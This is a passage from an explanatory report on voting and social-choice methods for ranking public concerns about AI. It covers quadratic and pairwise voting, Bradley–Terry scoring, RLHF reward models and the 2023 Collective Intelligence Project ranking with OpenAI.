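| Quadratic, equal power (29 people) | 43.0% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 8.1% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 power (30) | 32.7% | 30.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, equal power (27) | 39.4% | 29.3% | 19.0% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, 20/80 power (28) | 40.4% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 14.0% |

All four groups ranked the options in the same order, with more specific facts first. Across the 114 participants, that option led the analysis of emotions by an average of 11 points, about three times the standard error if the shares a person gives to the two options are unrelated. The true standard error is probably larger, because tokens spent on one option can't go to the other. Still, the agreement between groups is fair evidence that participants wanted more facts.

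The differences between groups are much less reliable. When voting power was unequal, the lead for facts was smaller under quadratic voting (2 points instead of 17) but larger under weighted voting (16 points instead of 10). Participants also varied widely in how they divided their tokens. In the first group, for example, the share given to facts had a standard deviation of 34 points, so the 95% margin of error on its average is about plus or minus 12 points. The 10-point drop in support for facts between the two quadratic groups is only 1.4 times its standard error.

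Sharma and colleagues emphasise another gap, between user feedback and the analysis of emotions. When power was unequal, this gap narrowed by about 2 points with quadratic voting and 5 with weighted voting, which they attribute to the early adopters. But the standard errors on those changes are roughly 8 and 7 points. The averages also count everyone's division of tokens equally, however many tokens they held, so they can't show how much the people with most of the tokens changed the final result.

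Participants were generally satisfied with the process. Average satisfaction was highest, at 4.17 out of 5, in the quadratic voting group with unequal power, where a fifth of the people held most of the tokens. It was 3.89 in the quadratic voting group with equal power, and 3.96 and 3.93 in the two weighted groups. On separate questions about democratic quality, people with equal power rated the process higher for political equality. Some participants doubted that anyone would carry out their decisions.

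These scores measure how people felt about the vote, not how well the ballot captured their priorities. Satisfaction can affect whether people accept the result or take part again, but an organiser who chose a ballot by satisfaction alone could pick the less informative one. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, participants rated the Likert version 8.5 out of 10 and the quadratic version 7.9, although the quadratic answers gave more detail about who wanted to act.

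Sharma and colleagues also write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one-person-one-vote would have. Their experiment could not test that claim because it had no one-person-one-vote group. Testing it would have required a comparison group casting one vote each on the same four options, and a count of how often the minority's preferred option won.

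## How pairwise comparison turns simple choices into a ranking

In a pairwise vote, software draws two risks from the list, such as cyberattacks and job loss, and the participant picks the one they think should come first. Another pair then appears, and the participant continues for as long as they like, with no credits to manage. The organisers combine everyone's picks into one ranking.

Voters cannot endorse every option in a pairwise comparison. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, see this as especially useful in policy and planning, where limited resources require setting priorities.

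### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

The simplest way to combine the picks is to calculate each risk's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. This works well if every pair comes up equally often. If not, a risk can get a high win rate by facing weak opponents. Suppose the picks for three risks are:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks against job loss | 50 | 30–20 |
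| Job loss against privacy loss | 200 | 160–40 |
| Cyberattacks against privacy loss | 7 | 6–1 |

Job loss won 180 of its 250 comparisons (72%), and cyberattacks won 36 of 57 (63%). Job loss therefore ranks first, even though people chose cyberattacks more often when comparing the two directly. Its win rate is high because 200 of its comparisons were against privacy loss, the weakest of the three.

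The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by taking the strength of each opponent into account. It gives each item i a positive score sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Only the ratios between scores matter, so privacy loss can have a score of 1. Job loss beat privacy loss four to one, so its score is 4. Cyberattacks beat job loss three to two, so their score is 1.5 times as high, or 6. With these scores, the expected result is that cyberattacks beat privacy loss in 6 of 7 comparisons, which matches the votes exactly. Averaging each risk's estimated win rates against the other two gives 73% for cyberattacks, 60% for job loss and 17% for privacy loss.

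Real answers rarely fit this neatly. If privacy loss had won three of its seven comparisons with cyberattacks, no set of scores would match all three results. Software would then search for the scores that make the actual answers most likely, which are about 4.9 for cyberattacks, 3.8 for job loss and 1 for privacy loss. With the best-fitting scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Cyberattacks, for example, would be expected to win 28.2 comparisons with job loss and 5.8 with privacy loss, which add up to the 34 they actually won.

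### Surveys that participants help to write

Salganik and Levy built a website, All Our Ideas, where participants can compare items and add their own. They call this a wiki survey, after Wikipedia. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office used the site to ask residents how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas of its own. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 ideas. Staff removed duplicates and unsuitable entries and put 244 of the new ideas to the vote.

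Participants wrote eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The winner was a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. In a similar OECD survey on education, participants wrote seven of the top ten. Participants' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' own, but there were many more of them and their scores varied more, so they included more of the best ideas and some of the worst. A vote limited to a fixed list of AI risks chosen by experts could therefore miss some of the public's highest priorities.

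The website calculates scores instantly with a slightly adjusted win rate:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2).

A new item starts with a score of 50, and each answer moves the score less than the one before. The formula doesn't account for the strength of an item's opponents, and someone who answers 100 times has 100 times as much influence as someone who answers once. In New York, a few very active participants gave a large share of the answers.

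For their own analysis, Salganik and Levy used a slower method that avoids both problems. They estimated how much each participant valued each item, using other participants' answers to fill the gaps. An item's score was the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to another randomly chosen item. The two methods gave similar results in both surveys, with a correlation of about 0.95, but the slower one took many hours to run.

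Random pairs slow manipulation because people can't choose which risks they vote on. With 24 risks, any one risk appears in only one pair in 12. But someone who wants job loss to finish first can vote against its main rival whenever that rival appears, and a patient person or an automated script can keep answering until it has appeared many times.

### How many answers a ranking needs

A list of m items contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 24 risks make 276 pairs. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the 2023 exercise with OpenAI, in which 1,000 Americans ranked 136 statements, or 9,180 pairs. Participants don't need to compare every pair, because each answer counts toward the win rates of two items.

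For a win rate near 50%, the usual 95% margin of error after n comparisons is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). With 24 risks, the number of answers needed is:

| Margin on each win rate | Comparisons per risk | Answers in total | People giving 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 1,152 | about 58 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 4,608 | about 230 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 12,804 | about 640 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they assume all answers are independent, and one person's answers about the same risk tend to agree. The margin of error on the gap between two risks is also about 1.4 times the margin on each risk's own score. If each score has a margin of ±5 points, the gap has a margin of about ±7, so risks at 57% and 52% are too close to separate. Estimating the results for all 276 individual pairs to within 5 points would take far more data, about 106,000 answers.

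In the New York survey, each of the 269 ideas appeared in an average of about 237 responses, which would give a margin of error of roughly 6 points if every response came from a different person. Some ideas were also added late and had less time to collect answers. Salganik and Levy therefore made the website favour pairs with few answers. Apart from a cap that stops one pair from appearing too often, a pair's chance of appearing is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is its number of answers so far. A pair with no answers is ten times as likely to appear as one with nine.

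Software can also choose the most informative pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer about two evenly matched risks provides nearly three times as much information about the gap between their scores as an answer about a pair that 90% of people decide the same way. With well-chosen pairs, a person with a perfectly consistent order for 24 risks could reveal it in little more than 80 comparisons, instead of all 276.

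If the software keeps pairing risks of similar strength, plain win rates no longer give a reliable ranking. The strongest risks are mostly compared with each other, as are the weakest, so every win rate moves towards 50%. Organisers who choose pairs this way need the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. Salganik and Levy add that people may dislike answering the most informative pairs and leave sooner, which could lose more information than choosing those pairs gained.

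### Getting more from each screen

Best–worst scaling is closely related to pairwise comparison. Participants see four or five risks at once and pick the most and least important. With four risks, the two picks determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the middle two unranked. With five risks, they determine the order of seven of the ten pairs. A risk's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people picked it as most important, minus the percentage in which they picked it as least important.

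Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and phrases. Online workers either rated how positive each term was on a nine-point scale or picked the most and least positive of four terms. The researchers repeatedly split each set of answers into random halves and compared the two resulting rankings. With all the data, the correlation between halves was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers, counting each choice from four terms as one answer.

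The difference was much larger for some difficult phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and only 0.17 for ratings. These phrases probably lie close together on the scale, as AI risks do on a scale of concern. The result is encouraging for organisers whose options are closely ranked, although people agree far more about whether a word is positive than about which risk a government should tackle first.

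*SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a language-processing competition that used the same method, cites evidence that reliable scores need about twice as many four-item sets as there are items. For 24 risks, that is 48 sets, with each risk appearing in eight. Organisers can divide the sets among participants so nobody sees them all, but many people still need to answer each set because opinions about risks differ more than judgements about words. The five results from one screen are less informative than five separate answers because they come from only two decisions.

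### What a choice between two risks leaves out

Voters have to pick one risk from each pair, even if they think both are urgent or neither matters. All Our Ideas offers an "I can't decide" button, but clicking it doesn't show which of those two views a voter holds. Like quadratic votes, win rates can't show how alarmed people are overall. They always average 50%, because every win for one risk is a loss for another.

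Choosing between two risks, like ranking them, doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one, although Bradley–Terry scores can look as if they measure this. If 90 of 100 people choose cyberattacks over job loss, cyberattacks get nine times the score of job loss, even if everyone considers the two almost equally important.

The same limitation can hide a deep conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a research survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), points out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a public that doesn't care which option wins from one split evenly between two passionate camps, because both give a 50–50 result. Several answers from the same person can reveal more, because analysts can see which preferences go together. How long people take to answer may also indicate something about how strongly they feel.

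Combining everyone's choices into a single scale can hide disagreement. Suppose 50 people rank cyberattacks first, privacy loss second and job loss last, and another 50 rank them in the opposite order. Every pair splits 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three risks the same score, even though no participant considers them equal.

Analysts can look for hidden groups of voters if they keep each person's answers together. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise data alone can't identify these groups in general, and rankings of three or more items are needed. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. Best–worst scaling with three items per screen would give a full ranking of those items from two picks.

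### When majorities run in a circle

Even if every participant has a consistent ranking, the majority may not. Imagine 100 people in three groups:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Cyberattacks | Job loss | Privacy loss |
| 35 | Job loss | Privacy loss | Cyberattacks |
| 25 | Privacy loss | Cyberattacks | Job loss |

Cyberattacks beat job loss by 65 to 35, job loss beats privacy loss by 75 to 25, and privacy loss beats cyberattacks by 60 to 40. Whichever risk an organiser ranks first, a majority would prefer another. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

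Win rates still put the risks in order, with job loss first at 55%, then cyberattacks at 52.5% and privacy loss at 42.5%. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same order and predicts that job loss will beat cyberattacks about 52% of the time, but it actually does so only 35% of the time. The published ranking would not show the cycle, so organisers should compare the model's predictions with the actual results for each pair.

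If everyone's ranking were random and independent, a large group would produce a cycle among any three risks about 9% of the time. A list of 24 risks contains 2,024 sets of three, so roughly 180 of them would be cycles. Real opinions have more in common than random ones, so cycles should be rarer in practice. They are most likely among closely matched risks, which are the ones the vote was supposed to put in order.

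### The same model in AI training

AI companies use pairwise comparison on a very large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts people's choices, and trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's score is the logarithm of s.

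Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this method ranks answers by Borda count when people disagree. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of beating the other answers, which equals its win rate if every pair is compared equally often. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each answer.

This is because, as in the first example, the best fit must make each item's expected number of wins match its actual number. A higher score means more expected wins against the same opponents, so items with more actual wins must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

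In a vote on AI risks, the Bradley–Terry model and plain win rates therefore give the same order if every pair gets the same number of answers. The model is useful only when risks face different opponents. Both methods also share the weaknesses of the Borda count. An item can lose even if it beats every other item head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out. Disinformation lost this way in the earlier example with 21 voters, with an average win rate of 60% compared with 70% for cyberattacks. Near-duplicate items on the list can also change the order.

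Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imaginary chatbot for college applicants to show how this can do harm. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Poorer students need the information badly, but they are a minority, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20 each gain 10, including it would bring a net benefit of 120 units but still lose the comparison by 80 to 20.

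There is also a proof that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from pairwise comparisons, however many people answer. The standard method finds this order if differences between people affect every option in the same random way. That condition is unlikely to hold for the Pell Grant, which matters a lot to one identifiable group, or for AI risks that threaten particular occupations.

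Their experiment used real training data that Anthropic had collected in two parts. In one part, people picked the more helpful answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both.

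The researchers then trained a model that estimated a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Answers that were helpful but harmful got a wide range because the two groups of comparisons disagreed about them. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the combined model's rate from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The organisers of a risk vote could similarly publish how much opinions about each risk vary, so that a divisive risk doesn't look the same as one with moderate support from everyone.

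### How a fitted model can reverse a unanimous choice

A reward model also has to score answers nobody has compared, so it can't store a separate number for every answer. It calculates scores from the answers' features instead. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the developer fits only the weights. They tested two basic requirements:

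- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce it, the model should do so.

They proved that Bradley–Terry and a broad class of similar methods can fail both, even with everyone's complete ranking. A simplified version of their proof uses four answers, with length and accuracy measured relative to answer C:

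| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two-thirds of people like long answers but care twice as much about accuracy, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The other third care only that answers are short, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C, but the best Bradley–Terry fit, which puts a weight of about 0.33 on length and 0.21 on accuracy, gives D a slightly lower reward than C.

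This error occurs because the other five comparisons involve much larger differences in length and accuracy, so they largely determine the weights. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the total error. The model also fails the majority test, because two-thirds of people rank the answers A, B, D, C, an order the model can produce with other weights.

This failure doesn't occur when each of 24 risks has its own score and every pair gets the same number of answers, because a risk that everyone prefers to another will then have a higher win rate. The failure could occur if an organiser uses AI to predict scores for risks that participants have not compared.

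Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with a more complex model, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of limited size. They also found that, under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in which answers can differ and the differences are equally large. Developers could therefore improve the result by choosing comparisons more carefully, although majority consistency can fail even then.

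### Other ways to combine the comparisons

Ge and colleagues propose a method based on the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat by a majority. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the items that a weighted-sum model can put there without breaking a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. This meets both requirements, but it assumes that a weighted sum can represent each person's ranking. The researchers present the method as theory and don't claim that it trains better chatbots.

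Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a small correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as any cycles allow. The corrections can't be applied to new answers, so a second version also adjusts the weights to reduce the errors made without corrections. On a real dataset of people's preferences, this produced 16% fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, a useful but modest gain.

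Another approach doesn't require a single best answer. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot so that its answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any alternative chatbot. For a fixed list of options, this means choosing at random with calculated probabilities. In the three-group cycle above, the probabilities are 50% for cyberattacks, 20% for job loss and 30% for privacy loss. No other choice, random or fixed, would beat this lottery on average. A chatbot can easily vary its answers, but a regulator would struggle to defend choosing its first priority by lottery.

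*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the two methods by their distortion. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. It depends on β, a measure of how reliably people pick the option that benefits them more. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning achieves this limit, while the standard method's distortion is at least about β when β is large. At β = 5, even the best method could deliver only about 40% of the possible benefit for some populations, though typical losses may be much smaller.

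*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers developers several training formulas, each matching a different voting rule, so that they choose a rule deliberately. This is good practice for a risk vote too. Organisers can easily rank the risks by both win rate and the Copeland rule, using the same answers. If a risk changes position, its rank depends on the choice of rule as well as on public opinion.

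Organisers can also look for several answers that each suit part of the public. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to turn 100 Americans' written opinions on abortion into five statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the public. In a second survey of 100 people, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A consultation on AI risks could similarly publish a short list of priorities for each large group, but a regulator that can act on only one risk would still have to choose between the groups.

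## A pairwise ranking of AI concerns by 1,000 Americans

In June 2023, 1,000 Americans used pairwise comparison to rank what would make AI safe for the public. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to help steer new technology, ran the exercise on the All Our Ideas website. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took part as a "committed audience". It agreed to attend a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the results, but did not commit to following them.

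The organisers wanted the ranking to guide evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause. In a talk with OpenAI, *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), the project's co-founder Saffron Huang said hardly any of the evaluations people might want existed yet. With a ranking, resources could go to the most important evaluations first.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the method and results. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. The organisers told recruits that the results would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. For two weeks, participants chose between endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" and continued "I want to make sure...". They could also write their own. The final list had 136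 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

### What came first and last

All Our Ideas scored the statements by win rate. These are the five highest and five lowest, in shortened form:

| Statement | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI, because relying too much on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
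| AI has controls for fact-checking, detects hate speech and planned violence, and refuses harmful questions | 64 |
| AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and the people developing it are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| The model repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
| AI is dangerous, and governments should regulate it like nuclear weapons | 35 |
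| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| AI runs wild, without regulations or disclaimers | 20 |

Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. The organisers also sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by average score. Oversight came first, followed by understanding and governance. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other category of specific risk, and opposition to heavy regulation came last.

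The organisers concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The second claim has good support, since participants chose the call to drop regulation in only a fifth of its comparisons. That statement may have lost some votes because its wording didn't fit the opening of the sentence, but the statement in second place was also ungrammatical.

The support for regulation is harder to interpret. "Sufficient" regulation means whatever each voter thinks is enough, and the demand to treat AI like nuclear weapons scored 31 points lower. In their discussion of regulation, the organisers quote the two lowest statements but leave out the nuclear weapons statement, which came third from last. They removed a statement that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" from the vote because nobody could act on it. Voters could therefore consider having no rules, but they had no chance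 to support having no AI, which nearly half of voters did in the French consultation a year later.

### How far the scores separate the statements

Neither the organisers' report nor the account by Citizens Foundation, which runs All Our Ideas, gives the number of votes, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Other projects suggest a plausible range for the number of votes per person. Participants in the New York survey on the same website gave about 22 answers each, and *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reports nearly 100,000 votes from just over 1,500 people, or about 65 each.

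If all votes were independent and each statement appeared equally often, the margins would be:

| Answers per person | Comparisons per statement | 95% margin on the gap between two high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 147 | ±11 points |
| 22 | 324 | ±7 points |
| 50 | 735 | ±5 points |
| 100 | 1,471 | ±3 points |

If each participant gave 22 answers, no statement that scored 60 or more would be clearly behind the winner. It would take about 74 answers per participant to separate first place from fifth, and about 1,160 to separate first from second. Even 10 answers per participant would clearly separate the top of the list from the bottom.

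Near-duplicate statements on the list give another check on the ranking's precision. A statement about preventing misinformation came 8th, and one about preventing disinformation came 35th. Two statements about assessing the harms of AI after its release came 22nd and 33rd. Some voters may have distinguished misinformation from disinformation, since disinformation is deliberate. But an organiser who funded only the top 20 concerns would have funded work on misinformation and not on disinformation.

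The success of participants' own statements is unlikely to be pure luck. If the order were random, all top five would come from the 44 participant statements about once in 330 times. Salganik and Levy found a similar pattern in New York. But chance affects late additions more, because they tend to collect fewer answers. Several winners also combined more than one concern. The third-placed statement covered false information, hate speech, violence and harmful questions, so it could attract people who cared about any of them.

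The sample was representative on four measures, but the votes may not have been if a few participants cast many of them. The report doesn't show whether this happened. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, and the published results don't make clear whether their votes counted towards the ranking.

### Why governance finished ahead of specific risks

The organisers' main finding was that people cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A ballot that mixes harms with ways of handling them can produce this result even if nobody's main concern is governance.

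Suppose 100 people vote on four harms and human oversight of AI. Each harm is the greatest concern of 25 people, and everyone puts oversight second because it might help with their own concern. They choose at random between the other three harms. Oversight beats each harm by 75 to 25. It therefore has a win rate of 75%, compared with about 44% for each harm, although nobody ranked it first.

That would still be useful to a government choosing one broadly popular measure, but much less useful to a laboratory choosing which harm to test for. The organisers acknowledge that the leading concerns went beyond what evaluations could cover.

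The categories add another source of uncertainty. Governance contained 32 statements, while oversight and understanding had five each and two categories had three. Replacing a statement that scored 67 with one that scored 50 would lower the average by 3.4 points in a category of five, but by only about 0.5 in governance. Governance's high rank therefore depends less on any single statement than the ranks of oversight and understanding do. But the organisers wrote about two-thirds of all the statements and set the category boundaries.

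The published category sizes add up to 166, although there were only 136 statements. Some statements may have belonged to more than one category, which would bring the category averages closer together.

The winning statement mentions both understanding AI and relying on it too much, so a vote for it could mean either. The organisers made overreliance one of their four main findings. But the category for understanding came second of 15, while the category for effects on thinking skills, where the organisers suggested testing for overreliance, came 12th. This suggests that understanding may have attracted more of the votes than overreliance did, though the evidence is limited because the thinking skills category had only three statements.

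### From the ranking to OpenAI's response

The organisers expected the results to inform model evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation, according to *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's overview of its projects. Andresen (2023) told readers of OpenAI's forum much the same in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*.

Only one of the final report's six recommendations was for a new kind of evaluation, which would measure overreliance. The others were for companies to monitor models after release, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their models, explain the technology more clearly, and create forums for public input.

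Six participants discussed their concerns with OpenAI at the roundtable. More than 300 of the 1,000 had wanted to take part in further conversations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* review after nine months. The organisers spoke to the first few volunteers for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were seriously interested. One of the six compared chatbots with GPS, which she thought had weakened people's ability to find their way, and worried that AI would do the same to critical thinking. The discussion showed what overreliance meant to these six people, but not how many of the other voters had the same thing in mind.

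In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. It pointed to its discussion of the problem in the GPT-4 System Card, a safety document it had published in March 2023, before the vote. It also mentioned its AI literacy work, a network of outside testers, and grants to ten teams working on public input. OpenAI committed to research and partnerships "aligned with the report's recommendations", but it didn't promise a particular test, deadline or change to a release.

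*Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*, an outside account from Democracy Technologies, also notes the lack of specific steps. It adds that the Collective Intelligence Project took no money from the developers it worked with and kept editorial control. That independence makes the findings more credible but gave the organisers no power over what OpenAI did next.

Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in the July talk that the company might act slowly because changes to a model's training can have unintended effects on a very large number of people. She accepted that delay could make the process seem less legitimate, and suggested that OpenAI explain publicly why it did or didn't act on a result. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledged in its review that most such exercises, including its own, were advisory and created little accountability.

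### OpenAI's later work asks about individual answers

After its grant programme, OpenAI formed a team to build public input into the training and behaviour of its models, as it announced in *Collective Alignment*. In the team's first full trial, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Instead of ranking broad concerns, they ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. The account doesn't mention the 2023 ranking.

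OpenAI compared people's choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that the reasoning model had already been trained on human preference data, so the agreement may partly reflect that training rather than the document.

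This process had a clearer route to a decision than the 2023 vote did. Researchers and AI software turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed some and rejected some. But staff made the final choices, and nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they meant. Participants also judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. Their rankings could show which answer about a political controversy they preferred, but not whether OpenAI should work on political persuasion before emotional dependence.

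The same participants also rated what they wanted each answer to do or avoid (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). They scored six criteria from −10 to +10, using positive scores for what an answer should do, negative scores for what it should avoid, and scores further from zero for what they cared about more. They could add their own criteria, and they could give every criterion a 10.

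The researchers then scored each new answer by adding up the weights of the criteria it met. A criterion's weight was its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. Broad support increased a criterion's weight, but one enthusiastic person could match a much larger group. For example, a criterion that one person rated 10 would have the same weight as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

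Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They tested both versions with 982 people and 140 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's overall order for about three-quarters of the pairs. The short version did as well as the full one, which suggests that a few top criteria can capture most of what a group wants from an answer. But the method chose criteria separately for each prompt, so it didn't rank AI risks by priority.

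In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Asking the public how to weigh these values when they conflict would require a different ballot from those used in the two earlier exercises.

### The Collective Intelligence Project's later surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project now collects opinions through repeated international surveys. Its *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in which people answer questions and deliberate online. Companies, governments and researchers can submit questions and can also become committed audiences for the results, as OpenAI did in 2023. One 2025 round was about AI agents that act on a person's behalf.

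These surveys cover many subjects but don't rank the risks. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers how people use AI, how much they trust it and what effects they expect. For example, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 55% expected good jobs to become harder to find. The questions were different, so the higher figure for children's dependence doesn't necessarily mean people would rank it above jobs.

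Attachment to chatbots finished among the bottom five concerns in the 2023 ranking. Opinion may have changed as more people used chatbots for emotional support, but the later question was about children, was asked in many countries and didn't require people to choose between concerns. Repeating the pairwise vote with the same wording and a similar American sample would show whether attachment has risen in the ranking.

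The organisation has also returned to its original aim of shaping evaluations. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, in 2025 about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. The process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. The organisers chose the risk, and the public then helped decide what a test for it should measure.

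In the 2023 talk, Divya Siddarth, the project's other co-founder, justified this approach by saying that different groups can each add the tests they care about without first agreeing on one set of values. A developer can run many such tests on the same model, which makes a strict ranking less necessary at that stage. But if the model fails several, the developer still has to decide which problem to fix first.

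## Participatory budgeting puts a price on each choice

Which problem to fix first depends partly on what each fix costs. Approval votes, quadratic votes and pairwise comparisons leave cost out, so a risk can top the list even if nobody could afford to do much about it. Participatory budgeting puts a price on each measure and limits the total cost of the measures chosen.

Porto Alegre, Brazil, started participatory budgeting in the late 1980s, and hundreds of cities now use it. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, describe the usual steps. Residents propose projects, often at public meetings. The organisers keep the feasible ones, and either city staff or the proposers estimate the cost of each. Residents vote on this shortlist, a rule turns their votes into a list of funded projects, and the city later reports on progress.

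Ideally, voters would judge whole budgets, because the value of one measure can depend on what else gets funded. But a list of 24 measures has more than 16 million combinations, so in practice people vote on the measures one by one.

### Four kinds of budget ballot

Cities have used four main kinds of ballot. The examples come from Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, and from Goel and colleagues:

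| Ballot | What each voter does | Cities that have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited choice | Ticks up to a fixed number of projects | Rome (3), Lyon (10), Warsaw (15) |
| Knapsack | Picks any projects whose total cost fits the budget | Madrid, Reykjavik |
| Ranking | Puts a few projects in order | Kraków (3), Gdynia (5) |
| Points | Divides a few points among projects | Gdańsk (5), Toulouse (7) |

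Only the knapsack ballot makes voters keep within the budget. Goel and colleagues show why this matters using an example with a $300 budget and three projects. Project A costs $300 and is the best single project. Projects B and C cost $200 and $100, and together they are worth more than A. A voter who can tick only one project will naturally choose A and cannot say that B and C would be a better use of the same money. On a knapsack ballot, the voter can pick both B and C.

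A knapsack ballot also stops voters from endorsing everything. If the measures on the list cost 400 in total and the budget is 100, each voter can support at most a quarter of the list by cost. Average support for the measures, weighted by cost, therefore can't exceed 25% of voters.

Goel and colleagues also proved that honest voting is the best strategy on a knapsack ballot if the organisers can fund part of a measure and voters care only about how many dollars separate the final budget from their ideal one. The second condition is demanding because it excludes anyone who would be far more upset to lose a dollar for cyber defence than a dollar for retraining. Such a voter may gain by voting tactically.

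### How a visible budget changes people's choices

In four US votes in 2015, residents filled in an official limited-choice ballot, and some then tried a knapsack ballot as an experiment. Goel and colleagues compared the average cost of the projects that would win under each:

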